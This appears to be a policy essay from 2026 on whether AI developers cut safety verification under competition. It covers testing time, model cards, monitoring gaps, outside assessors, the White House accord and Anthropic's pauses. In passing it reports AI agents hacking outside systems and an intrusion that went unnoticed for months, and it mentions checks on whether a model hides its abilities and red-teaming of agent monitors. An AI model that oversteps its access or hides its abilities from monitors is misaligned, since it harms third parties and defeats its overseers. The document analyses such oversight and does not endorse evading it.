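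A deficiency rate depends on both the quality of the audits and how hard the inspectors look. The rate would fall from 20 to 8 percent if 60 percent of the bad audits became good ones, or if the audits stayed the same and inspectors missed 60 percent of the faults they used to find. The published rates aren't enough to tell which happened. In the same year, PCAOB staff found faults in 66 percent of the brokerage audits they inspected, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). They had certainly not stopped looking, but that rate had also fallen, from more than 75 percent.

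*PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), published by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, describes the results as a sign of meaningful progress but warns that they were never meant as a full measure of a firm's quality. A second team could settle the question by re-inspecting some of the same audits without knowing the first team's findings, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

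### Do inspections reduce harm?

None of these cases shows how much good an inspection does. Comparing inspected workplaces with others doesn't show this either, because inspectors tend to go where accidents have happened. Those workplaces look more dangerous than average before a visit, and they may improve afterwards simply because a very bad year is often followed by a more normal one.

Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) avoided this problem in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* by studying inspections that California's workplace safety agency had chosen at random in high-hazard industries. They compared later injury claims at 409 randomly inspected workplaces with those at 409 similar workplaces that had been eligible but not selected.

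Injuries fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The margins of error are wide, and the true fall in injuries could be anywhere from 2 to 18 percent. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect, and because the inspected workplaces were selected at random, inspectors could not have picked places that were about to improve.

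The study found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, had worse credit ratings, or were more likely to close. This matters for the argument about competition because many of their rivals weren't inspected. If complying had been very expensive, those figures should have shown it. But the study could have missed a fairly small loss, and a workplace inspection doesn't keep a product off the market for weeks while a competitor launches its own.

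The task also suited inspection, because the inspectors were looking for known dangers, such as a machine without a guard, that an employer can often fix within days. Workplace injuries are frequent, so a few hundred workplaces were enough to detect a modest improvement. The study provides little evidence about disasters that happen once in decades, because the 818 workplaces would probably not have had one even without inspections.

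### How well the comparison fits AI

All three industries have older and clearer standards than AI. FAA officials could object to Boeing's changes because a regulation required the company to follow its approved procedures, and an audit inspector can compare a file with a written rule. An AI developer that drops a test can call the change an improvement in method, as Boeing did, but without such a standard, outsiders would find it harder to object. Even an old standard can become hard to use, though, as Boeing's removal instructions did when they got longer with each attempt to fix them.

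Failures are also easier to count in these industries. A missing door plug is obvious, whereas the New South Wales intrusion by OpenAI's agents went unnoticed for months. Having few incidents to study makes AI checks even harder to evaluate. If incidents happen independently, a study like the Californian one needs about 1,500 of them in the group without inspections to detect a 10 percent fall reliably. At ten serious AI incidents a year, that would take about 150 years. Evidence on AI checks will therefore have to come mostly from planted faults and near misses.

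Products in the older industries change more slowly, which is probably the most important difference. Boeing was building 30 to 38 nearly identical 737s a month, and the system still failed when an inexperienced team got an unusual job, opening a door plug. Each frontier model is new, and developers keep changing the tools their agents can use, so much of the work of internal reviewers and outside assessors is closer to that unusual job than to fitting the same bolt on every aircraft. Boeing's case for sampling would apply best to automated tests that run the same way on every model, but those are already the cheapest layers to keep.

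Aircraft makers and AI developers also face different private losses from a failure. An aircraft maker's mistakes can badly hurt its customers, who can put pressure on it in response. After the accident, Alaska Airlines grounded its 737-9s and expanded its own inspections of aircraft on Boeing's production line. Most people an AI system could harm have no such leverage over its developer.

Checks should be easier to enforce in AI development in one respect. Boeing depended on a mechanic to know that the job needed a record, and investigators who looked for security video showing who had closed the plug found that the company kept recordings for only 30 days. A developer can have software record every action an agent takes and refuse to continue until a reviewer signs. The developer would still need to keep the records long enough for someone to examine them, and give the reviewer enough time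 to read them before signing.

We can't tell from these cases how often checks are skipped. The door plug became famous because it failed, and the drug plant backlog became public because Congress asked for a count. The many inspections that were done properly received much less attention. Even so, the cases make it hard to assume that a layer of verification exists just because a company's policy requires it. The bolts, the foreign plants and the audit steps were all subject to mandatory checks at the time.

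## What AI developers have cut and kept so far

Nobody counts skipped checks at AI developers the way the GAO counts drug inspections. Outsiders learn about them from leaks, the developers' own reports, and the few assessors to whom developers give access. In the known cases, developers have given a layer of verification less time or fewer people, delayed its results until after the release, left it out, or kept it.

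### Testing times

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023, but by April 2025 some had less than a week with a new model, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the Financial Times's eight sources, all familiar with the matter, also described fewer resources and less thorough work. OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI.

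If a new model would bring in $50 million a week, as in the earlier example, cutting the wait for testing from six months to one week brings forward about $1.25 billion of sales. That is far more than a developer could save on computing power or testers' pay.

OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Its updated Preparedness Framework, published a few days after the story, added that OpenAI expected to release upgrades more often and needed tests that could keep up, with slower expert studies as a check on the automated ones. This argument is reasonable when the release is a small upgrade to a well-studied model. It is weaker for a model with new abilities, because automated tests can only detect what their designers thought to test for. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only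 two months into testing.

OpenAI also replaced some tests with checks after release. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, and planned to handle them through its terms of use and by monitoring for violations once a model was public. That can work for harm that builds up slowly and shows up in the developer's own records, but it does nothing about harm that happens before release, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

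Giving outside assessors six months with the finished model wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack either. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that they often got only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, and that the incident arose much earlier in development.

The record since 2025 doesn't show a steady decline in verification. METR evaluated GPT-5 for OpenAI a few months after the Financial Times story, and its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) called the work a big step forward. METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning, which helped it judge whether GPT-5 was hiding abilities. OpenAI also answered a new checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading.

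Anthropic has kept outside tests before release too, but they have been small. In June 2026 METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on what the model could do. It couldn't, and said it would need to build more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. For Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR had ten business days of access and relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. The tests were therefore weak partly because METR lacked enough hard tasks, and extra weeks of access would have helped only if METR had used them to write harder ones.

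### Late and missing safety reports

Developers normally publish a system card or model card when they release a model, describing its abilities, its risks and how it was tested. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental and that it had already tested the model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card about six weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

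Google may have finished every test before the release and been slow to write up the results, but outsiders can't tell from a late report. By the time they can point out a flaw in the tests, people have been using the model for weeks. OpenAI said it published no report on GPT-4.1 because the model wasn't a frontier model. A developer that decides for itself which models count as frontier models can drop the report without breaking its own rule.

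Competition explains these cases less well than it explains short tests. Writing up finished tests costs very little compared with developing a frontier model, and it needn't delay the release. But if the tests weren't finished, the developer had a strong reason to release the model first and publish the results later.

### Gaps in monitoring

METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when outside testing of its monitoring began. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

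This is the clearest case of a developer restoring a missing layer, even though OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. It is less clear how much credit the outside testers deserve, because the Hugging Face attack happened the same summer and would have pushed OpenAI towards wider monitoring anyway. The testers' contribution may have been to show exactly what was missing, and their published report lets outsiders hold OpenAI accountable for the fix.

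In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous uses of a model, had a gap in its coverage for eleven months. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company then revised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic didn't know about the gap and was presumably paying for the filter throughout. A regular test with planted examples might have exposed the gap within weeks.

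In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had watched for catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage. It is hard to tell whether this cut the company's internal review or only reorganised it. The same people might now do the same work under another manager, or the work might get less time and carry less authority. Even insiders can struggle to know. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete, a newsletter on AI, in 2025 that information about safety procedures was so compartmentalised that they could never be sure which promises the company had made or whether it had kept them.

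### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic lets METR criticise its risk reports in public. This layer has changed a good deal in a single year.

In March 2026 METR published reviews of two successive versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In May METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI speeding up AI research, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the sample size and the wording of the questions, and noted its own earlier finding that people answer such surveys inaccurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could substantially speed up research long before it could do all of the work itself.

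Anthropic gave METR far more to work with for the August report. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an eleven-week assessment, from 12 August to 29 October. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, or roughly half a year of one person's work. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic supplied free tokens but did not pay METR.

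METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it used to, but it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused most of the increase, perhaps 80 percent.

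In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was accurate on that indicator, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In Anthropic's defence, the company also said in the private report that its estimate was more likely too high than too low.

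The choice of words matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed, so the filing didn't concede METR's point. Still, Anthropic's public position had changed considerably from "not yet" three months earlier.

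Readers can't check most of this for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said rivals could have used the confidential details to speed up their own work. That is a competitive reason, but it can also be a safety reason, since helping rivals go faster could make the race more dangerous. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk and to list the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

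Even these terms were better than those of another review two weeks earlier. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the internal report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But people who see only published reviews wouldn't know if another had been vetoed.

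### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff members: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation. What happened is still disputed.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that there was a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't publish the details or connect the dismissals with METR. The company also said in a statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

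Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. The three argue in the letter that OpenAI was making up its policies for the inquiry as it went along, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni, who was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable, says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

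Wang's case didn't involve outsiders. She had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove that access, but that it didn't. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information about a new OpenAI model to the press.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is right without seeing its evidence. A company needs to enforce rules on confidential information, partly because it would otherwise be reluctant to let assessors in. But the effect on other employees depends on what they believe happened. If a researcher thinks that answering an assessor frankly carries a 1 percent chance of losing a job worth $1 million to them, a frank answer has an expected cost of $10,000 and gains them nothing. It makes sense for them to say less, even if management sincerely wants the assessment to succeed.

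That would damage outside assessment more than a cut in its budget. In criticising audits, Chiodo said that documents are no substitute for talking to people, and METR relied on conversations with staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside organisations. Less than six weeks later, OpenAI published protocols for its embedded assessors that included a section on discussions with employees. Clear rules should make it less risky for staff to answer frankly, provided they trust the company to apply the rules fairly.

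The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or to narrow outside access. OpenAI still works with METR, one of the four organisations it took on in November. But access is narrower than the company had promised. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke in September of "employee level" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but credits OpenAI for choosing credible assessors when nobody was forcing it to.

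The pilots are also short. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site examining the company's alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six spending four months on site examining training, evaluations and internal use. Apollo is allowed to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so it could at least say if OpenAI denied it access to something important.

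### Competition or other causes

| Case | What happened to the layer | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's testing time, 2025 | Shortened | Automated tests (OpenAI); haste (testers) |
| OpenAI's manipulation tests | Left out | Usage rules and checks after release |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro model card | Delayed | Experimental release |
| GPT-4.1 system card | Left out | Not a frontier model |
| OpenAI's monitoring of training runs | Missing, then restored | Focus on the work it thought riskiest |
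| Anthropic's classifier | Partly missing for 11 months | Anthropic hadn't noticed |
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5 | Kept, with more information | |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic | Kept, with more access and heavy redactions | Protecting information from rivals |

The case that competitive pressure leads developers to cut verification is strongest for testing time. Insiders linked the shorter tests to the race, and delay is the largest burden of verification under the skip condition. OpenAI's 2025 framework also explicitly lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

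Anthropic's classifier gap doesn't fit this explanation, because a company gains nothing from a broken filter that it believes is working. The reason for OpenAI's monitoring gap is less clear. The company may have misjudged the risk or been saving computing power, and a company in a hurry is more likely to do both. Nobody has published the internal discussions that would show which of these causes applied.

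Most of the layers that developers kept require little money or time from them. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and its tests of Mythos 5.1 needed only ten days of access. Its assessment lasted eleven weeks, but Anthropic published the results for Mythos 5.1 about three weeks into it, so the company evidently wasn't holding back models until METR finished. A developer under intense competitive pressure could keep all of these layers without losing much to its rivals.

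Some layers survive competition between developers, perhaps because several developers accept them together. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. All four took part, and none gained a lead over the others by joining. Developers have also accepted expensive delays on their own, which would be unexpected if competition always prevailed. OpenAI halted training after the July attack, and Anthropic has postponed its next large training run.

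Anthropic's redactions suggest that competition can weaken a layer of verification without removing it. The assessors saw the evidence and published a conclusion, but other experts can't test their reasoning. The missing evidence matters more here than in a routine audit because METR says much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

The record also overrepresents developers that disclose problems. Anthropic looks worse in the table because it reported its own classifier gap and let METR publish criticism. A developer that never looked for such a gap, or allowed no outside reviews, would look better. For the same reason, the small number of known cases at Google, Meta and xAI is no evidence that they skip fewer checks.

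If developers published when each tester first got access to a model and when the tests ended, researchers could see whether testing times shrink when a rival is about to release something. That would help to separate competition from other causes. Outsiders now usually know only the release date, and for the most important comparison, between six months of testing and less than a week, they rely on what unnamed testers told a newspaper.

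## Voluntary commitments to keep the layers

A developer that has kept a layer so far can still drop it before the next release. If it wants rivals, customers or a government to rely on the layer, it has to make a promise they can believe. They have good reason to believe it if outsiders can see when the promise is broken, if the developer loses more than it gains by breaking it, and if only someone who doesn't gain from skipping the layer can decide to skip it.

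Strength in one of these respects can partly make up for weakness in another. For example, who decides hardly matters if everyone would notice a breach and the penalty would be ruinous. But even a huge penalty has no effect if nobody can detect the breach.

### Giving up the decision, or a deposit

Checks stop looking worthwhile once they have deterred misconduct. One answer to this commitment problem is to put someone with different incentives in charge of the checks. *Delegation as Commitment* (Melumad and Mookherjee, 1989) studies a government that can't bind itself to a policy on income tax audits. It shows that such a government can do as well as one that can bind itself, if it hands the audits to a manager and publicly commits to the right pay contract. The manager's pay can depend on totals, such as the tax collected and the money spent on audits, so the government doesn't have to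 look into individual cases.

In the earlier example, auditing 20 of every 100 reports deterred lying, at a cost of 5 per audit. Suppose the owner pays a separate manager 6 for each of those audits. The manager earns 1 per audit whether or not it finds anything, so it keeps auditing even after everyone has become honest. The owner pays 120 per 100 reports instead of 100, and the extra 20 makes its promise to keep auditing credible.

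The owner still has a reason to undo the arrangement. Once everyone is honest, it could offer the manager 30 to do nothing, and the manager would gain 10 and the owner 90. Delegation therefore works only if outsiders can see the contract and the two sides can't secretly change it. Paying per audit also rewards careless audits, so someone has to repeat a few of them, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

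An AI developer could do something similar by signing a three-year contract with an assessor and paying in advance. Skipping the assessment would then save no fees, but it would still avoid the delay. To remove that incentive, the developer would also have to give the assessor, or directors with no stake in the launch date, the power to hold back a release.

Another option is a bond, money that the developer deposits with a third party and loses if it skips the layer. In a race, the middle layer from the earlier example costs $1.15 million, including the delay, but is worth only $72,000 to a developer that bears a tenth of the loss. Skipping it gains the developer about $1.08 million, so a slightly larger bond would be enough to deter this if outsiders always noticed a skipped check. If they noticed one in four, the bond would have to be about $4.3 million. At the same detection rate, the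 bond for a model that brings in $50 million a week would have to be about $200 million.

As with a catastrophe bond, the developer's bankruptcy can't prevent the penalty from being collected. But a catastrophe bond pays out only after a disaster, while a skipped check can come to light within weeks. If the developer could recover its money after any test that nominally met the requirement, it would run token tests. If its rivals received the forfeited money, they would have a reason to watch for breaches but also to invent them, so a neutral party would have to judge whether a breach had occurred. None of the real commitments below comes with a bond.

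### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the agreement that Gan assessed in his model. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which mainly makes chips. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers are not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises the four layers that each company should have:

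- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team confirms that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

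Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start". Semafor later called it "nonbinding" in a report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

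The accord had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force that the director of national intelligence chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company promised | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | An announcement |
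| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Nothing, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | At most, that the meeting took place |

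By early January, anyone will be able to check which companies have named an auditor. That is an improvement on September, but the auditors have no set date to finish, and nobody is required to publish what they find. A company could meet the deadline for hiring one by engaging ten people for a year or one person for a week. The findings go to a committee of the company's own board, so rivals and customers may never see them.

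The accord tells companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" (as reproduced in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026), wording that left open who would choose the auditor and pay for it. The December promise is instead to hire one, which suggests that the party under inspection would pick the inspector, the arrangement that made garages lenient in New York and Chile. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) raises the fair question of who will audit the auditors, although her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule that required it.

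A breach has no stated penalty. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force has told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". A government can hurt a company's business without a formal penalty, for example by buying from its rivals. But a company can't easily weigh such a threat against a week's sales, and officials may prefer to overlook a breach by a company they get on with.

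The accord also says that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law, so a breach could lead to rules that the companies would rather avoid. But all six would share the cost of those rules. Suppose one company's breach adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a law that would cost each company $100 million. The expected cost to all six is $30 million, but the company responsible counts only its own $5 million. The threat is weaker still because Trump has resisted calls for new AI safety rules.

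The accord leaves most of the decision-making power with management. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives could also dismiss warnings from the kind of internal team described in the accord. The board committee is the best candidate for Melumad and Mookherjee's separate manager, since its members' pay needn't depend on a launch date. But directors answer to shareholders, who gain from an early release. The accord also leaves unclear whether the committee may stop a release, though a determined committee could argue that it needs that power to make sure problems get fixed.

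The accord's one real strength is that six companies accepted the same layers on the same dates, so none of them loses ground to the others by hiring an auditor in December. That may be enough for layers that cost little and delay nothing. It does much less for a layer that takes weeks, because a company can sign the contract on time and release its next model before the auditor has finished. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and they could use those meetings to settle what counts as an audit and when it has to end.

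### Clauses for when a rival moves first

The largest developers also have their own safety policies, and several of these make some promises depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done so and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

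Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of the same year warned that Google might use some measures only if other developers adopted similar ones. In 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had an exception much like OpenAI's. A new version in February 2026 separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

Supporters of such clauses argue that a developer that keeps its layers when its rivals don't can fall behind them without making anyone safer. The argument is most convincing for misuse. Suppose ten people a year would try to use a developer's model to help them make a weapon, and its safeguards would stop all ten. If a rival then releases an equally capable model without safeguards, and nine of the ten switch to it, the developer's safeguards stop only one. A layer that was worth $720,000 to society is now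 worth $72,000. If it costs $150,000, even a developer that cared about everyone's losses would have a reason to drop it.

This argument fails for accidents. When a rival stops monitoring its agents, the developer's own agents are no less likely to break into somebody's servers, and monitoring them prevents as much harm as before. A rival's shortcut could therefore justify weakening the filters against misuse, but not cutting the layers meant to detect a model acting on its own.

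Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices attract recruits and customers and push other companies to copy them. He says this works better for the leading company, although he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. A developer that keeps every safeguard and falls far behind may set an example that nobody follows. But this reasoning can excuse almost any shortcut, since the developer can always say that it will use its lead responsibly later.

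Critics of the clauses worry that each company that uses its exception will lead another to do the same. OpenAI's rule that it stay more protective than the rival ought to prevent this. If the rival's safeguards block half of all dangerous requests, OpenAI can weaken its own only if they still block more than half.

But each company measures its own safeguards and may overrate them. Suppose two companies each overrate their own by 10 percentage points and rate the other's correctly. One drops to 50 percent. The other drops to 41, believing it is at 51. The first now has a less careful rival, so it drops to 32, and the second then drops to 23. Neither has knowingly broken its rule. If an outside assessor measured both companies with the same test, the decline would stop at 50 percent.

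An outside assessor would also help judge whether the trigger has been met. A rival's release is public, but its safeguards are mostly hidden, and a company in a hurry can easily persuade itself that they aren't "comparable". Under OpenAI's framework, OpenAI decides whether a rival has moved first, whether the overall risk would rise and whether its own remaining safeguards are stronger. The exception's most useful feature is the promise to announce any change, which makes its use visible, but the announcement comes from the company that gains by using it.

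### Anthropic's steps of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced three steps that Anthropic was taking without waiting for its rivals. It had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

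*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's paragraph on the six-week training delay. Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and to improve its alignment. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. For a company three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks is nearly half the lead.

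The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, expects the delay to matter much less. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the group's model, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. His estimate and Amodei's can both be right, because Amodei was counting the delay to one training run. Anthropic's researchers keep working during that delay and apply what they learn to the run when it starts.

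The 14-day wait looks smaller than the training delay but could slow progress more, because it holds back each new model's contribution to the next, while the training delay happens only once. If Anthropic kept up the wait throughout the takeoff period, the group estimates that AI would fully automate AI research about two weeks later and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants a law to set such waits at 60 to 90 days. The group estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, generously assuming that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. All these figures are medians from very wide ranges, and Anthropic has promised the 14-day wait only as an experiment.

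The number of days of delay is also an incomplete measure of a step Anthropic took to improve security. If the six weeks let it finish work that later stops someone from stealing the model, a forecast of when capabilities arrive would not include that benefit. Lifland's larger complaint is that the steps are far too small. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and an agreement with China.

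Outsiders can see whether Anthropic keeps the pause on releases, because a new model on general sale would be obvious, though the company could offer a model to selected customers and argue that this isn't a general release. Nobody outside the company can see when a training run starts, or whether researchers waited 14 days before using a new model. "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos," Anthropic wrote in a June 2026 post quoted by Wall Street Journal reporters Olson and Schechner.

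The assessors now working inside Anthropic could close much of this gap by publicly confirming the dates. A start date reveals little that a rival could use, and checking it would take hours. The assessors could also say whether anyone made exceptions to the 14-day wait, but this is harder to check because a researcher can use a new model for many small tasks that might or might not count as capabilities research.

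If Anthropic broke one of these promises, the main damage would be to its reputation with staff. Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Nobody has measured this effect, and he has an obvious motive to believe in it. But recruits who joined because of a practice would have a reason to leave if they found out it had stopped. Experienced researchers are scarce, so their departure could be a more serious penalty than anything in the White House accord.

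Anthropic still decides when its filters are good enough to release models again and when its security is good enough to start training. The 14-day wait ends on a fixed day, whether or not anyone has finished checking the model. Anthropic could make the wait a much firmer layer by requiring an assessor to report before it ends.

A delay that has already happened is still better evidence than a promise, because a company that cared only about speed wouldn't have accepted it. How much better depends on what it cost. If the next model reaches customers six weeks late, and such a model brings in $50 million a week, Anthropic will have put $300 million of sales at risk. If the company makes up most of the time, as the forecast of two to three days suggests, the sacrifice will have been much smaller than it sounded. Either way, the delay doesn't commit Anthropic to holding back the model after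 next.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic has been more cautious about larger steps. Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026 it supported a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs" close to the frontier, in more than one country, stopped on the same terms. It argued that whoever carried on "could inherit the lead". OpenAI argued that no single lab should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By November, Amodei was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

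A promise to act once others do requires nothing of a company until they act, which may never happen. Suppose five labs each have an independent 80 percent chance of agreeing to a pause. If the pause needs all five, it has a 33 percent chance of happening. If it needs only four, the chance is 74 percent. A company that sincerely wants a pause should therefore say exactly how many labs it needs, and which ones. If it says only that "multiple" labs must agree, it can decide afterwards that too few did.

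A promise to keep checking unless a rival stops is different, because the check is already in place. It can also give the rival a reason not to stop. In the earlier example of two fully liable developers, one that skips the check alone gains $430,000 more from a release than if both checked. If the other developer then drops the check too, the first makes $370,000 less on every later release than if both had kept checking. After two of those releases, it is worse off than if it had never skipped.

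An unconditional promise gives up this threat. If a developer will keep checking whatever happens, its rival can skip the check every time and keep the advantage, while the careful developer is $430,000 worse off on each release than if both skipped. A large company could afford that for years, but its investors might not let it.

However, the threat deters a rival only if the rival would be worse off when both skip. When each developer bears just a tenth of the loss from a defect, both prefer that neither runs the check, and a clause about rivals gives them a respectable excuse to drop it. Each release without the check leaves society $370,000 worse off on average, regardless of which developer skipped first.

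Whether a promise should depend on what rivals do therefore varies by layer. Automated tests, internal monitoring and visits from outside assessors cost a large developer little compared with its sales, and they needn't delay a release for long. A rival that skips them gains only a small advantage, so a developer can reasonably promise to keep them whatever others do. But it makes sense to tie a promise of long delays to what rivals do, because a company that slows down alone gives up much of its lead and, in Gan's estimates, achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would.

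If a developer wants an exception for a layer that protects the public, it can at least make the exception hard to abuse. The exception could apply only to misuse, expire after a few months unless the developer justifies it again, and take effect only when an outside assessor confirms that a rival has dropped its safeguards. The assessor would also need access to the rival's systems, which the developer cannot promise on the rival's behalf.

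## Laws that require the layers

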